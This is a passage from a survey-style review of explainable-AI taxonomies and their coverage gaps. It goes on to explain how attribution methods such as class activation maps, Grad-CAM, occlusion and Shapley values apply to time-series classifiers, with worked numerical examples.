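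Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add the explainer's methodology. They give each method three labels:

- Scope is local, global or both.
- Methodology is backpropagation, perturbation or neither. Backpropagation methods pass gradients or similar quantities backwards through a network. Perturbation methods change the input and watch the output.
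- Usage is intrinsic or post-hoc.

The methodology label matters in practice because a perturbation method usually needs only the model's outputs, while a backpropagation method needs its internals. But of the 29 methods in Das and Rad's summary table, 13 use backpropagation, six use perturbation and ten use neither. The two main classes also overlap. Zeiler and Fergus's work appears in the chapter on perturbation because they covered parts of the image, but the summary table lists it under backpropagation because they also traced activity back to the pixels with a "deconvolution" network.

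The summary table also has a column for model-agnostic and model-specific methods, but it adds no information because all 23 post-hoc methods are labelled "agnostic" and all six intrinsic methods "specific". Several of these labels are wrong under the usual definition. For example, class activation mapping explains an image classifier by adding up the activity maps of its last convolutional layer, and assumes a particular kind of layer between these maps and the output. It therefore cannot explain a random forest, or a network whose owner reveals only the outputs. Das and Rad seem to call a method model-agnostic if it works on more than one neural network architecture.

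### What the user receives

Vilone and Longo (2021) sort methods by output format. Bodria and colleagues also start from the explanation that the user receives, but sort it by the type of data as well. Their aim is to guide a user from a given black box to the methods that are compatible with it. They favour recent methods with usable code, and describe these types of explanation:

| Data | Types of explanation specific to the data | Types available for all three |
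|---|---|---|
| Tables | Rules, feature importance | Prototypes, counterfactuals |
| Images | Saliency maps, concept attribution | Prototypes, counterfactuals |
| Text | Sentence highlighting, attention | Prototypes, counterfactuals |

Concept attribution measures how sensitive an output is to a concept the user supplies, for example how much the presence of stripes affects the label "zebra". The other types also appear in Guidotti and colleagues' list of explanators.

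Sorting methods by data type is convenient for someone who knows their data but not the literature. It also gives different names to the same calculation. LIME's weights are called feature importance for tables, saliency maps for images and sentence highlighting for text. A user who has both tables and images could easily miss that the same method works on both.

The recurrent classifier does not fit neatly into any of the three rows, even if it reads text. Bodria and colleagues define attention-based explanations as a matrix of scores showing how the words in a sentence relate to each other. A classifier with one weight per step produces a list, which is closer to sentence highlighting. If the classifier reads measurements instead of text, none of the rows applies.

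### Merging the schemes

Schwalbe and Finzel tried to combine these schemes. They searched Google Scholar for taxonomies and surveys from 2010 to 2021, scanned the titles of the first 300 results of each search, and followed the references in the promising papers. They found more than 70 surveys and describe over 50 of them in detail. They collected the terms that the surveys use to classify methods, matched the synonyms, and arranged the concepts in the order someone would follow to build an explanation system. Their taxonomy has three main branches.

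The first branch is the definition of the problem. It covers the task, the type of input and how interpretable the model is. Here Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish four cases, where most surveys have only ante-hoc and post-hoc:

- People can understand an intrinsically interpretable model directly.
- A blended model combines an opaque part with an interpretable one, such as a neural network with logical rules that constrain its outputs.
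- A self-explaining model returns an explanation along with its prediction.
- An opaque model needs a post-hoc explainer.

The recurrent classifier is self-explaining under this scheme, because Schwalbe and Finzel follow Gilpin and colleagues in counting attention maps as explanations produced by the model itself. This avoids having to call the classifier either "transparent" or "post-hoc". Neither term fits well, because the network is still a black box in most respects but its attention weights do not come from a separate explainer.

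The second branch describes the explainer by its input, output, interactivity and mathematical constraints. Under input, Schwalbe and Finzel add a hybrid class between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Their example is DeepRED, which extracts rules from a neural network by working backwards layer by layer and fitting decision trees between the layers. It needs the layers' outputs but not the full architecture.

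Under output, they separate the object of explanation, the output type and the presentation, which other schemes often mix. The object can be the model's processing or inner representation, as in Gilpin and colleagues' scheme, but also its training, its uncertainty or the data. The output type can be a rule, a prototype or a set of feature scores, among others. The presentation can be a picture, text or sound. LIME's output type is therefore feature importance, whether the user sees coloured patches or highlighted words.

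The rest of this branch covers traits that the other schemes mostly leave out. Some systems let users correct a model through its explanations. CAIPI, for example, lets them correct labels and respond to wrong explanations. The branch also covers constraints, such as how many times an explainer has to query the model. Queries can be expensive, and the model's owner may limit them to stop people from searching for inputs that fool the model.

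The third branch contains measures of quality. Schwalbe and Finzel divide these by how much they depend on people, following Doshi-Velez and Kim. Functionally-grounded measures, such as faithfulness, need no human judgement. Human-grounded measures test people's understanding, often on a simplified task. Application-grounded measures assess performance on the real task, for example whether doctors make better diagnoses with the system's help.

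Schwalbe and Finzel call their taxonomy complete for the literature they searched, but acknowledge that their search terms and current research interests bias it. A trait that earlier surveys overlooked could therefore be missing from the merged taxonomy too. The taxonomy's list of input types includes tables, language, graphs, images, point clouds and audio, but not time series in general.

### LIME and the recurrent classifier compared

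RETAIN gives the recurrent classifier a definite place in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' scheme. For the other schemes, the last column of this table applies the surveys' general definitions:

| Survey | Main question | LIME | Recurrent classifier with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | What does the explanation describe? | Processing (linear proxy model) | Explanation-producing system |
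| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Does the model need an explainer? | Post-hoc, model-agnostic; both simplification and local explanation | Post-hoc chapter, under recurrent networks |
| Das and Rad | What is the explanation's scope, and how does the explainer work? | Local and global, perturbation, post-hoc, model-agnostic | Not listed; by definition local, intrinsic and model-specific |
| Bodria and colleagues | What does the user receive for this type of data? | Feature importance on tables; local, post-hoc, model-agnostic | For text, attention or sentence highlighting |
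| Schwalbe and Finzel | Which traits does the explanation system have? | Local, post-hoc, model-agnostic; feature importance for processing | Self-explaining, model-specific; attention map |

The surveys all treat LIME as an explainer for an existing model, and their main disagreement is whether it is also global. Das and Rad say it is, because they count the extension SP-LIME. SP-LIME explains many inputs separately, then picks a small set of explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. Each explanation is still local, but the user sees a range of the model's behaviour. Schwalbe and Finzel, and Bodria and colleagues, label only the basic method.

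The surveys differ much more in where they place the recurrent classifier, because it combines the model and the explainer. A scheme that first separates the two has no obvious category for it.

Some other conflicts have nothing to do with the schemes. Three surveys use almost the same labels, but apply them differently to these methods:

| Method | Das and Rad | Bodria and colleagues | Schwalbe and Finzel |
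|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Model-agnostic | Model-agnostic | Model-specific |
| Trepan | Not listed | Model-specific | Model-agnostic |
| Neural additive models | Intrinsic, global | Post-hoc, local | Not listed |

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output among its inputs by passing it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. It needs the network's weights, so Schwalbe and Finzel are right to call it model-specific. They are also right about Trepan, which only queries the model. A neural additive model trains a small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so each feature's effect can be plotted as a curve. This makes the model interpretable by design, and Das and Rad's labels fit it better. Anyone who filters a catalogue by these labels could miss a suitable method or pick one that cannot run on their model.

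### Words with more than one meaning

The surveys also define "interpretable" and "explainable" in incompatible ways. Gilpin and colleagues regard every explainable model as interpretable, but not the reverse. They call a description interpretable if people can understand it, while explainability also requires completeness, meaning an accurate account of how the system operates. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property of a model's design, and use explainability for anything that clarifies how a model functions, including post-hoc methods. In their terms, a neural network with a good post-hoc explainer is therefore explainable but not interpretable, a combination that Gilpin and colleagues' definitions rule out.

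The term "black box" is just as ambiguous. Das and Rad call a network a white box if its architecture and parameters are known, though they add that knowing these doesn't make it explainable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "black box" as the opposite of "transparent". A large network with published weights is therefore a white box by Das and Rad's definition but a black box by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues'.

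Different measures of explanation quality also share the name "completeness". Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Schwalbe and Finzel use the word for the size of the region in which an explanation stays faithful. In Integrated Gradients, it means only that the scores add up to the change in output. An attribution can easily be complete in this last sense and still be useless for predicting what the model does with another input.

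"Consistency" also has more than one meaning. Schwalbe and Finzel use it for the requirement that models with identical behaviour get identical explanations, which Das and Rad call implementation invariance. Lundberg and Lee use it for the rule that a feature's score must not fall when its contribution rises. Two explainers described as consistent may therefore meet different requirements.

### Chapter plans and empty cells

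Schwalbe and Finzel criticise most earlier taxonomies as shallow, limited to a subfield or little more than a chapter structure for a survey. The last criticism explains some of the odd placements, such as RETAIN's among the post-hoc techniques, because a chapter structure needs a main place for every method, even one that belongs in several. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that many methods fit different branches "depending on the angle the method is looked at". This does little harm when the scheme only helps people read the survey, but it matters more when researchers use the scheme to look for gaps.

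Schwalbe and Finzel suggest looking for untried combinations of traits. Separate labels, like Das and Rad's, should be better for this purpose because they allow every combination. In Das and Rad's summary table, all six intrinsic methods are global, so the cell for methods that are both intrinsic and local is empty. It is empty because of the methods they chose to list. The recurrent classifier with attention belongs in that cell, and Gilpin and colleagues had described attention networks two years earlier. A researcher would therefore have to search the literature on each model family before calling the empty cell a gap.

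## Why the surveys cover images, text and tables best

Some claimed gaps cover entire types of data. In their 2018 preprint, Guidotti and colleagues discuss tables, images and text. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, "there is no work addressing the interpretability of models" for sequences, networks or spatio-temporal data (records of where and when something happened).

Guidotti and colleagues note this gap in the literature in a chapter on what makes a model interpretable, but they do not ask anyone to fill it. They repeat the point in a narrower form when they define their data types, writing that papers on opening black boxes do not take sequences, networks or mobility trajectories as input. The open questions at the end of the preprint do not mention data other than images, text and tables.

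### Earlier work on sequences

Several earlier papers contradict the claim. *Time Series Shapelets* (Ye and Keogh, 2009) classifies a series by whether it contains telltale subsequences, and presents this as an interpretable alternative to comparing whole series. Shapelets are an example of transparent box design, one of the survey's four problems, rather than a way to explain a black box. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2017) explains a black box by using class activation maps to find the part of a series that contributed to a convolutional network's label. Guidotti and colleagues also describe class activation maps, but only for images.

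Brain researchers had also worked on the problem. Das and Rad include a 2008 method by Grosenick and colleagues that aimed to improve the accuracy and interpretability of classifiers for functional MRI scans, which record brain activity over time. The reference list of Guidotti and colleagues' journal article, but not that of the preprint, includes a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on how to interpret the weights of linear models in neuroimaging.

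Two sensors are enough to show the difficulty that Haufe and colleagues describe. Suppose the first sensor records a brain signal s plus noise d, and the second records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second sensor looks as important as the first, though it records none of the signal. The model does rely on the second sensor, but anyone who reads the weights as a map of brain activity will wrongly conclude that the signal is also present there.

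The 2018 claim by Guidotti and colleagues was too strong when they made it. They could safely have said that none of the methods in their summary table was designed specifically for time series. Counting time series as tables does not justify the claim, because they name sequences as a separate form of data and so evidently did not mean to treat them as tables. This is true even though the preprint defines tabular data as records that share the same set of features, which series of equal length fit if every time point is a column.

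### How a search misses a literature

Search terms can easily exclude such papers. Das and Rad used keywords such as "explainable deep learning" and "interpretable machine learning", but neither phrase occurs in the abstract of the shapelet paper or of Wang and colleagues' paper. For *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms like "explain*" and "interpretab*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. This search would find the shapelet paper, whose abstract contains "interpretable", but would miss Wang and colleagues' paper, whose abstract instead refers to finding "the contributing region in the raw data".

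Bodria and colleagues then looked for papers that cited the ones they had found. This works well for finding newer work but rarely recovers an older paper that the first search missed. They chose among the results by citation count, venue and code availability, though they kept some papers without code that had more than 150 citations. These rules make sense for a survey that also benchmarks methods, but they favour topics that are already popular.

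Surveys also reuse categories from earlier surveys. Bodria and colleagues call tables, images and text the three principal data types recognised in the literature, citing Guidotti and colleagues' survey among others. Das and Rad use the same three labels in their summary table, where "any" means only "Image, Text, or Tabular". The table has no label for brain scans, so they listed Grosenick and colleagues' brain-scan method under text.

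The separation between research communities may also explain some of the omissions, but not all. Haufe and colleagues published in a neuroscience journal, where a computer scientist might not look. But Ye and Keogh presented shapelets at KDD, the same data-mining conference where Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME seven years later. Their different aim probably mattered more than the venue. They were proposing a better classifier that people could also interpret, so a reader looking for explanation methods could easily pass over it.

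Surveys of explanation methods for time series and for graphs have since appeared. Bodria and colleagues cite one of each in the 2023 journal version of their survey, which adds both data types to the images, text and tables covered in the 2021 preprint. For time series, the new taxonomy includes a score for each point and a matrix of attention scores between points. For graphs, it includes scores for nodes and for edges. But the journal version still focuses on the original three types and puts the other two in a separate section "for the sake of completeness".

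### Counting the methods

The main table in Guidotti and colleagues' preprint lists 54 methods, with the black box and the data type for each. Counting the rows gives this breakdown:

| Black box | Tables | Images | Text | Any data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Deep neural networks | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Tree ensembles | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Support vector machines | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
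| Any model | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| None (transparent design) | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 54 |

Tables account for 40 of the 54 methods and images for only six. Five of the six image methods explain deep networks, while every method for the older model families works on tables. Most surprisingly, nine of the 12 methods listed under "any model" work only on tables.

Support vector machines have the fewest methods. An appendix to the preprint counts papers instead of methods, and lists 3 for support vector machines, 9 for tree ensembles, 10 for deep networks, 11 for other neural networks and 12 for agnostic methods. The third paper on support vector machines, by Martens and colleagues, compares existing techniques. These numbers make the shortage look worse than it was, because agnostic methods also work on support vector machines (LIME's inventors tested it on one) and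 the main table leaves out extensions and derived works.

By contrast, Das and Rad's summary table labels 22 of their 29 methods as image methods, three as methods for tables, one as a method for text and three as suitable for any of these. Das and Rad survey deep learning, and half of the deep-network methods in the earlier preprint are also for images, so the difference between the two papers does not show that the field switched from tables to images between 2018 and 2020.

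Some labels also understate the range of data a method works on. Das and Rad label Integrated Gradients as an image method, although another of their tables records its use on a translation network. Guidotti and colleagues list it under "any". A count of labels therefore shows which data the surveys associate with each method, but gives only a rough idea of where the method works.

### Possible reasons for the imbalance

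One possible reason is that images and trained image models are easy to obtain. Das and Rad used an already trained image classifier to compare eight explainers, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on just four photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Two of the evaluation benchmarks they review also rely on public images. In the first, researchers paste objects from one collection into scenes from another, so that they know which part of the picture a model should ignore. In the second, people mark the relevant parts of ImageNet photographs, and researchers compare these marks with the explainer's.

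The UCR archive has offered labelled time series since 2002, and Wang and colleagues tested their networks on 44 of its datasets, so a lack of public data does not convincingly explain the thinner coverage of time series. The archive's class labels are enough to train a classifier, but they do not record which time points matter, so they cannot be used to check whether an explanation is right. ImageNet's class labels have the same limitation, but almost anyone can mark which part of a photograph shows a koala.

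A second possible reason is that people can check an image explanation by eye. Das and Rad show a photograph of a sandbar, which a classifier recognised with a probability of 38%. Integrated Gradients highlighted the beach, some plastic chairs and a little of the sky, which Das and Rad found reasonable because people expect a sandbar to involve a beach. Few people would have similar expectations about the vibrations of an electric motor, though an experienced engineer might. Readability depends on the reader as well as the data, since a cardiologist can read an electrocardiogram that means nothing to most patients.

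The surveys offer little evidence on how readable different kinds of data are. Guidotti and colleagues call the table the most understandable format, citing a study by Huysmans and colleagues. But that study compared decision tables, trees and rules as forms of predictive model. It did not test whether people understand tabular data better than images or signals. Guidotti and colleagues also found no paper with real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

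Checking by eye can also mislead. Das and Rad describe a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who compared the maps an explainer produces for a trained network with those it produces for the same network with random weights. If the maps barely change, they cannot show much about what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular way to highlight pixels, failed this test. Researchers may well have developed so many image methods because pictures are easy to look at, but that doesn't show that the methods are faithful.

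A third reason is that some explainers, including LIME, need recognisable parts to switch on and off, such as image patches, words or table columns. A heart recording has no equally obvious parts. One could divide it into single measurements, fixed intervals or whole heartbeats, and each choice can give a different explanation. Guidotti and colleagues count this need to convert every kind of data into on-off parts as a weakness of LIME. The argument is plausible for LIME and similar methods, but it does not explain why gradient methods were also slow to reach time series. Those methods can score each measurement separately, but a person must then make sense of thousands of scores.

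### What the lists of challenges ask for

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, collected the challenges and research directions that other authors had proposed. They searched eight databases up to February 2021 and selected 58 papers, 50 of them surveys and the other eight taken from those surveys' reference lists. Under the heading "XAI for non-image, non-text, and heterogeneous data", they write that researchers have concentrated on images and text, while sequences, graphs and spatio-temporal data are "not well explained". They do not mention tables here, although tables are the most common data type in Guidotti and colleagues' count.

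Only four of the 58 papers appear under this heading, compared with 23 under the call for more formal definitions and measures, and the four make different suggestions. According to Saeed and Omlin, one suggests turning other data into images so that existing methods can highlight the important pixels. Another proposes adapting explainers to graphs without converting them to images, and developing new explainers for the information in a graph's structure. The remaining two concern systems that combine several kinds of data, such as a medical system that uses both scans and physical measurements. Saeed and Omlin mention sequences when they introduce the topic, but none of the suggestions they report is specifically about time series.

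Saeed and Omlin also reviewed Guidotti and colleagues' survey. They cite it under formal definitions and reinforcement learning, but not under other kinds of data. They seem to have read the "no work" statement as a description rather than a request, or to have overlooked it.

Requests for work on particular kinds of model are just as uneven. Saeed and Omlin's summary cites four papers calling for work on reinforcement learning, two on planning systems and one on agents that explain their own behaviour. Support vector machines, tree ensembles and graph neural networks have no entries of their own. The number of papers under a heading is a poor guide to the topic's importance, because survey authors often repeat one another's concerns and a neglected topic has few authors to raise it.

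*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo et al., 2024), a manifesto by researchers from several fields, lists 28 open problems in nine categories. Most of the categories concern explanations in general, such as how to evaluate them, suit them to people and limit the harm they do. One category covers the need to explain new types of AI, including generative models. Because it focuses on models that are attracting attention, it does little for older families with few explainers.

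The requests differ in wording as well as number:

| Survey | Time series and other sequences | Graphs | Agents and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues (preprint) | "No work" known, but no request | "No work" known, but no request | Reasons for the suggestions of recommender systems |
| Das and Rad | No request; future directions concern evaluation | No request | No request |
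| Saeed and Omlin | Sequences and spatio-temporal data "not well explained" | Adapted and new explainers for graph data | Separate entries for reinforcement learning, planning and agents |
| Bodria and colleagues (journal version) | Included in a separate section | Included in a separate section | Reference to a review of explainable agents |
| Longo and colleagues | No category of their own | No category of their own | Explanations for new types of AI, such as generative models |

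## Explaining a time series point by point

The most direct way to explain a model of time series is to score every measurement, much as a saliency map scores every pixel. Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2020), in *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification*, found that researchers increasingly did this with methods designed for images. These methods transfer easily because convolutional networks for images and for time series are essentially the same. Two longer surveys published soon after both warn that scores on a signal are harder to read than scores on a photograph.

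### Two surveys of time-series explanation

Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, sort methods by the model they explain. The methods for convolutional networks are post-hoc and either pass gradients backwards or alter the input, while those for recurrent networks mainly use attention, which is part of the model. Two further groups contain data-mining methods, which turn a series into symbols or fuzzy rules, and methods that show representative examples. Of the 31 methods in their summary table, 27 are for developers only.

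This arrangement suits readers who have already chosen a model, but it hides the fact that some methods work on several kinds of model. Rojat and colleagues describe all their post-hoc methods as specific to convolutional networks, but one of them, occlusion, needs only a model's outputs, and their table correctly labels it model-agnostic. They ask for explainers that exploit what is special about time series and for ways to extract the meaning of a signal automatically. They also want systems that interact with their users, and measures of how far people can rely on a model.

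Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, sort methods by the explanation the user receives. They began by searching titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a database of academic papers. They expected this search to miss work, because papers on shapelets use quite different terms from papers on deep learning, so they looked for more papers in each subfield and then applied a list of selection criteria. The subfield searches are a sensible way to handle the differences in vocabulary, but they make the search harder to repeat. The survey leaves out preprints, doctoral theses and classifiers that rely on complicated distance measures.

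Their taxonomy has three classes:

- A time-point explanation gives a relevance score rᵢⱼ to every time point i in every channel j.
- A subsequence explanation identifies stretches of the series that are responsible for the output.
- An instance explanation uses a whole series, such as a typical example or a counterfactual.

Other approaches, such as temporal logic and causal graphs, are grouped together. Time-point explanations use either attribution, where an explainer scores the inputs of a trained model, or attention inside the model. About two-thirds of the time-point papers use attribution.

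Time-point explanations are mostly local, while subsequence and instance explanations are more often global. Researchers have proposed time-point methods for univariate and multivariate series about equally often, but most subsequence and instance methods handle only univariate series. Theissler and colleagues call this a gap because multivariate series are common in practice. They also found fewer model-agnostic methods than model-specific ones, and no equivalent of the small decision tree that people can read without help. Decision trees for time series exist, but they first need a feature-extraction step that may be hard to understand.

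They end with eight research directions:

1. Explanations should go beyond highlighting parts of a plot, for example by describing patterns in words.
2. More explainers should be model-agnostic, because no single kind of model dominates time-series classification and people need to compare very different ones.
3. Some applications need explanations in the terms of their own field.
4. Explainers should be easier to use, with fewer settings and hidden assumptions.
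5. Researchers should test faithfulness more rigorously.
6. Researchers should also test whether the intended users understand the explanations.
7. A common software library should make explainers easy to compare.
8. Benchmark datasets should mark the parts of each series that determine its class.

The last four all concern testing or comparison, so the survey's requests are at least as much for evidence about existing explainers as for new ones. Theissler (2023) illustrated the first request a year later in a talk, *Explainable AI for time series classification and anomaly detection*. A heatmap shows where the influential measurements are, but not why they matter. A better explanation might be that a sensor is faulty because one signal rises while another stays constant. Theissler also repeated the call for model-agnostic explainers, but acknowledged working on a model-specific one.

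### Class activation maps

The clearest example of a method borrowed from images is the class activation map, or CAM. In *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Yan and Oates applied it to a convolutional network that reads a univariate series. The network slides small filters along the series in three successive layers. In the last layer, filter k produces an activation Sₖ(t) at each time t, which is large where the filter finds its pattern. The network then adds up each filter's activations over time and computes a score for class c as a weighted sum:

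g_c = Σₖ wₖᶜ × Σₜ Sₖ(t)

The weight wₖᶜ records how strongly filter k counts for class c. Since these are only sums, their order does not matter. Adding over the filters first gives one number for each time point, and these numbers are the map:

M_c(t) = Σₖ wₖᶜ × Sₖ(t), so that g_c = Σₜ M_c(t)

For example, suppose a network has two filters, one for sharp drops and one for plateaus, and reads a series with four time points:

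| | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the drop filter | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Activation of the plateau filter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Map for class A (weights 2 and −1) | −2 | 6 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Map for class B (weights −1 and 1) | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Class A has the highest score, 4, and its map shows that the drop at t = 2 contributed most. The map's entries add up exactly to the class score.

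The map is less exact about the input. In Wang and colleagues' network, the filters are 8, 5 and 3 points long, so each activation in the last layer depends on 14 consecutive measurements. A high value in the map therefore marks a neighbourhood of measurements rather than a single one. Šimić and colleagues make the same criticism, describing the result as an approximate region.

Wang and colleagues show maps for CBF, an artificial dataset whose three classes are cylinder (a plateau), bell (a slow rise with a sudden drop) and funnel (a sudden rise with a slow fall). The network classified every test series correctly. Its maps highlighted the long plateau for cylinder, the sharp drop for bell, and the sharp rise and subsequent decline for funnel. These features define the classes, so the maps look right. But they are a few chosen examples from an easy dataset, and the same comparison is impossible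 when the defining features are unknown.

Other researchers have found practical uses for the maps. Rojat and colleagues describe a system by Fawaz and colleagues that rates surgical skill from recorded hand movements. Trainee surgeons can use the map to see which gestures led the network to class them as novices. Oviedo and colleagues averaged the maps of all training examples in a class, turning these local explanations into a global one.

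*Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) applies CAM to rehabilitation exercises and explains that the scores use the weights of the predicted class. If the network misclassifies an exercise, the map shows the evidence for the wrong class. The map also has only one score per time point, however many channels the series has. In the rehabilitation data, that score covers the patient's whole pose, so a therapist can see when something mattered but not which joint was involved.

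CAM also requires a particular kind of network, one that pools each filter's activations over time and goes straight from there to the class scores. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by replacing the weights with gradients. For a series of length T, their method computes

αₖᶜ = (1/T) × Σₜ ∂g_c/∂Sₖ(t)

L_c(t) = max(0, Σₖ αₖᶜ × Sₖ(t))

The number αₖᶜ is the average rate at which the class score rises with the activations of filter k. This rate exists for any network with differentiable layers after the filters. In the example above, the class score is a weighted sum of activations, so every gradient for filter k equals wₖᶜ and Grad-CAM uses the same weights as CAM. Grad-CAM differs only in replacing negative values with zero, because they probably belong to other classes. The map for class A becomes 0, 6, 2, 0, and its sum of 8 no longer matches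 the class score of 4.

How much Grad-CAM's extra generality helps depends on the task. For images, Selvaraju and colleagues report that adapting a popular network for CAM raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. For time series, the structure CAM requires seems to reduce accuracy little. Wang and colleagues' network already has this structure, and it had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 18 of 44 datasets, more than any of the ten rivals it was compared with. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) notes that residual networks with the same pooling layer can use CAM too. Grad-CAM is more useful for other designs and for forecasts. Šimić and colleagues give the example of a network by Assaf and Schumann that predicts the output of a solar power plant. They also warn that levelled-off responses distort Grad-CAM's scores, as they do with plain gradients.

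### Neighbouring points and the division of credit

CAM and Grad-CAM only need to run the model on the original series. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP also run it on altered copies, and if they treat each measurement as a separate feature, many of these copies are unlike any series in the data. For example, a heart recording changes smoothly from one reading to the next, so replacing a single reading creates an artificial spike.

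Such a spike can distort the explanation. For example, a model might measure the jump between two neighbouring points, f = |x_t − x_(t−1)|. On a flat series where both points equal 4, the output is 0. If occlusion sets either point to 0, the output rises to 4, so each point gets a score of −4. Both points then appear to strongly suppress the output, but the series is flat and the occlusion created the jump.

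Correlated neighbours also raise a question that more realistic copies cannot settle. Suppose a model returns the latest measurement and ignores the one before it:

f(x) = x_t, with x_t = x_(t−1) = 4

The average at each point is 0, so there are 4 units of output to explain. Suppose also that the two neighbours are always equal, as an extreme case of a smooth signal. Shapley values need the expected output when the explainer knows only some of the points:

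| Known points | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x_t only | 4 | 4 |
| x_(t−1) only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| **Shapley values of x_t and x_(t−1)** | **4 and 0** | **2 and 2** |

The columns differ only in the row where x_(t−1) alone is known. If the explainer breaks the correlation, knowing x_(t−1) gives no information about x_t, whose expected value stays at 0. If it preserves the correlation, knowing x_(t−1) = 4 means that x_t must also be 4, so whichever point is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders then gives 2 to each point.

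The first method, marginal removal, gives 4 and 0 because it describes the function, which does not use x_(t−1). The second, conditional removal, gives 2 and 2 because it describes the information in the data, where either point is enough to know the output. For normally distributed points with equal variance and correlation ρ, conditional removal gives 4 − 2ρ and 2ρ. A correlation of 0.9, which is not unusual for a smooth signal, gives 2.2 and 1.8.

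Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a binary example with the same structure to argue for breaking the correlation. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output, however the measured quantities are related in the outside world. An input that the function ignores is therefore not a cause and should get no credit. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead regard the values that respect the correlation as the true ones. They warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model.

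Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of Shapley value depends on the purpose, and test this on two tasks. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they set up to ten features to their averages, starting from those with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the values came from the method that breaks correlations between features. In the second task, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to identify those 40. Values from the method that respects correlations recovered more of them. Using a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped, so choosing a better model can partly replace choosing a different kind of Shapley value.

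The same applies to time series. An engineer who wants to know whether one corrupted reading could have triggered an alarm needs "4 and 0", while "2 and 2" is more useful to a doctor who wants to know which part of a heartbeat contains the evidence. But the second kind of score also depends on how often the device takes a reading. If k neighbouring points are always equal, each gets 4/k, so doubling the sampling rate of a smooth signal roughly halves every score, even though the heartbeat and the diagnosis are the same.

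Because earlier points can cause later ones but not the reverse, a third answer is possible. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) distinguishes cases where one feature causes another from cases where both have a common cause. If a hidden common cause produced both measurements, the causal values match the correlation-breaking ones, 4 for x_t and 0 for x_(t−1). If x_(t−1) caused x_t, setting x_(t−1) to 4 would also set x_t to 4, and the symmetric version gives each point 2. An asymmetric version, which always adds causes before their effects, would give the earlier point all 4 units and the later point none, the reverse of the correlation-breaking values for the same model and input.

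*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses the term in its title for the condition under which a feature should score zero, and shows that "irrelevant" has several incompatible meanings. These include that the function does not depend on the feature, that the feature is not associated with the outcome, and that it adds no information to the other features. In the example, x_(t−1) is irrelevant in the first sense but not the second, since it is clearly associated with the function's output. Both points are irrelevant in the third sense, because each is a perfect copy of the other. The paper concludes that researchers should not substitute one method for another, or benchmark them against each other, unless both target the same meaning. This matters for time series in particular, since neighbouring measurements are nearly always correlated.

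### When zero means something

Many explainers represent a missing measurement by zero. Zero is usually a black pixel in a photograph, but Theissler and colleagues point out that in a time series it can have a meaning of its own that changes the class. On an electricity meter, for example, zero means that the household used no power, and a flat stretch at zero may be what identifies a power cut.

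Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give this flat stretch of zeros no credit, even if the model relied on it entirely. The formula multiplies each gradient term by the difference between the measurement and the baseline, which is zero here. Occlusion with zeros fails in the same way, because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing.

Rescaling the data does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues, for example, subtract the average of the training data and divide by its standard deviation, so zero becomes an average reading. But a run of average readings is a flat line, which the model may well treat as a pattern. Theissler and colleagues cite a study that proposes seven alternative ways to replace measurements. None is neutral for every dataset, so a careful user would have to try several and check whether the explanation stays the same.

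### Segments and windows

An obvious fix is to score groups of neighbouring points instead of single points. LEFTIST, a model-agnostic explainer by Guillemé and colleagues, cuts the series into segments of equal length. It replaces some segments with constant values or background from the training data, runs the model on the altered copies, and uses LIME or SHAP to score each segment. Theissler and colleagues place LEFTIST between time-point and subsequence explanations because its result can also serve as a heatmap.

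Segments resolve the dispute over "4 and 0" if both points fall in the same one. That segment scores 4 whether or not the method respects correlations, provided the other segments carry no information about it. But the dispute returns if a boundary falls between the two points. This helps explain why, as Mekonnen's *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* describes, different segment widths can produce different explanations and fixed segments may miss patterns that cross their boundaries.

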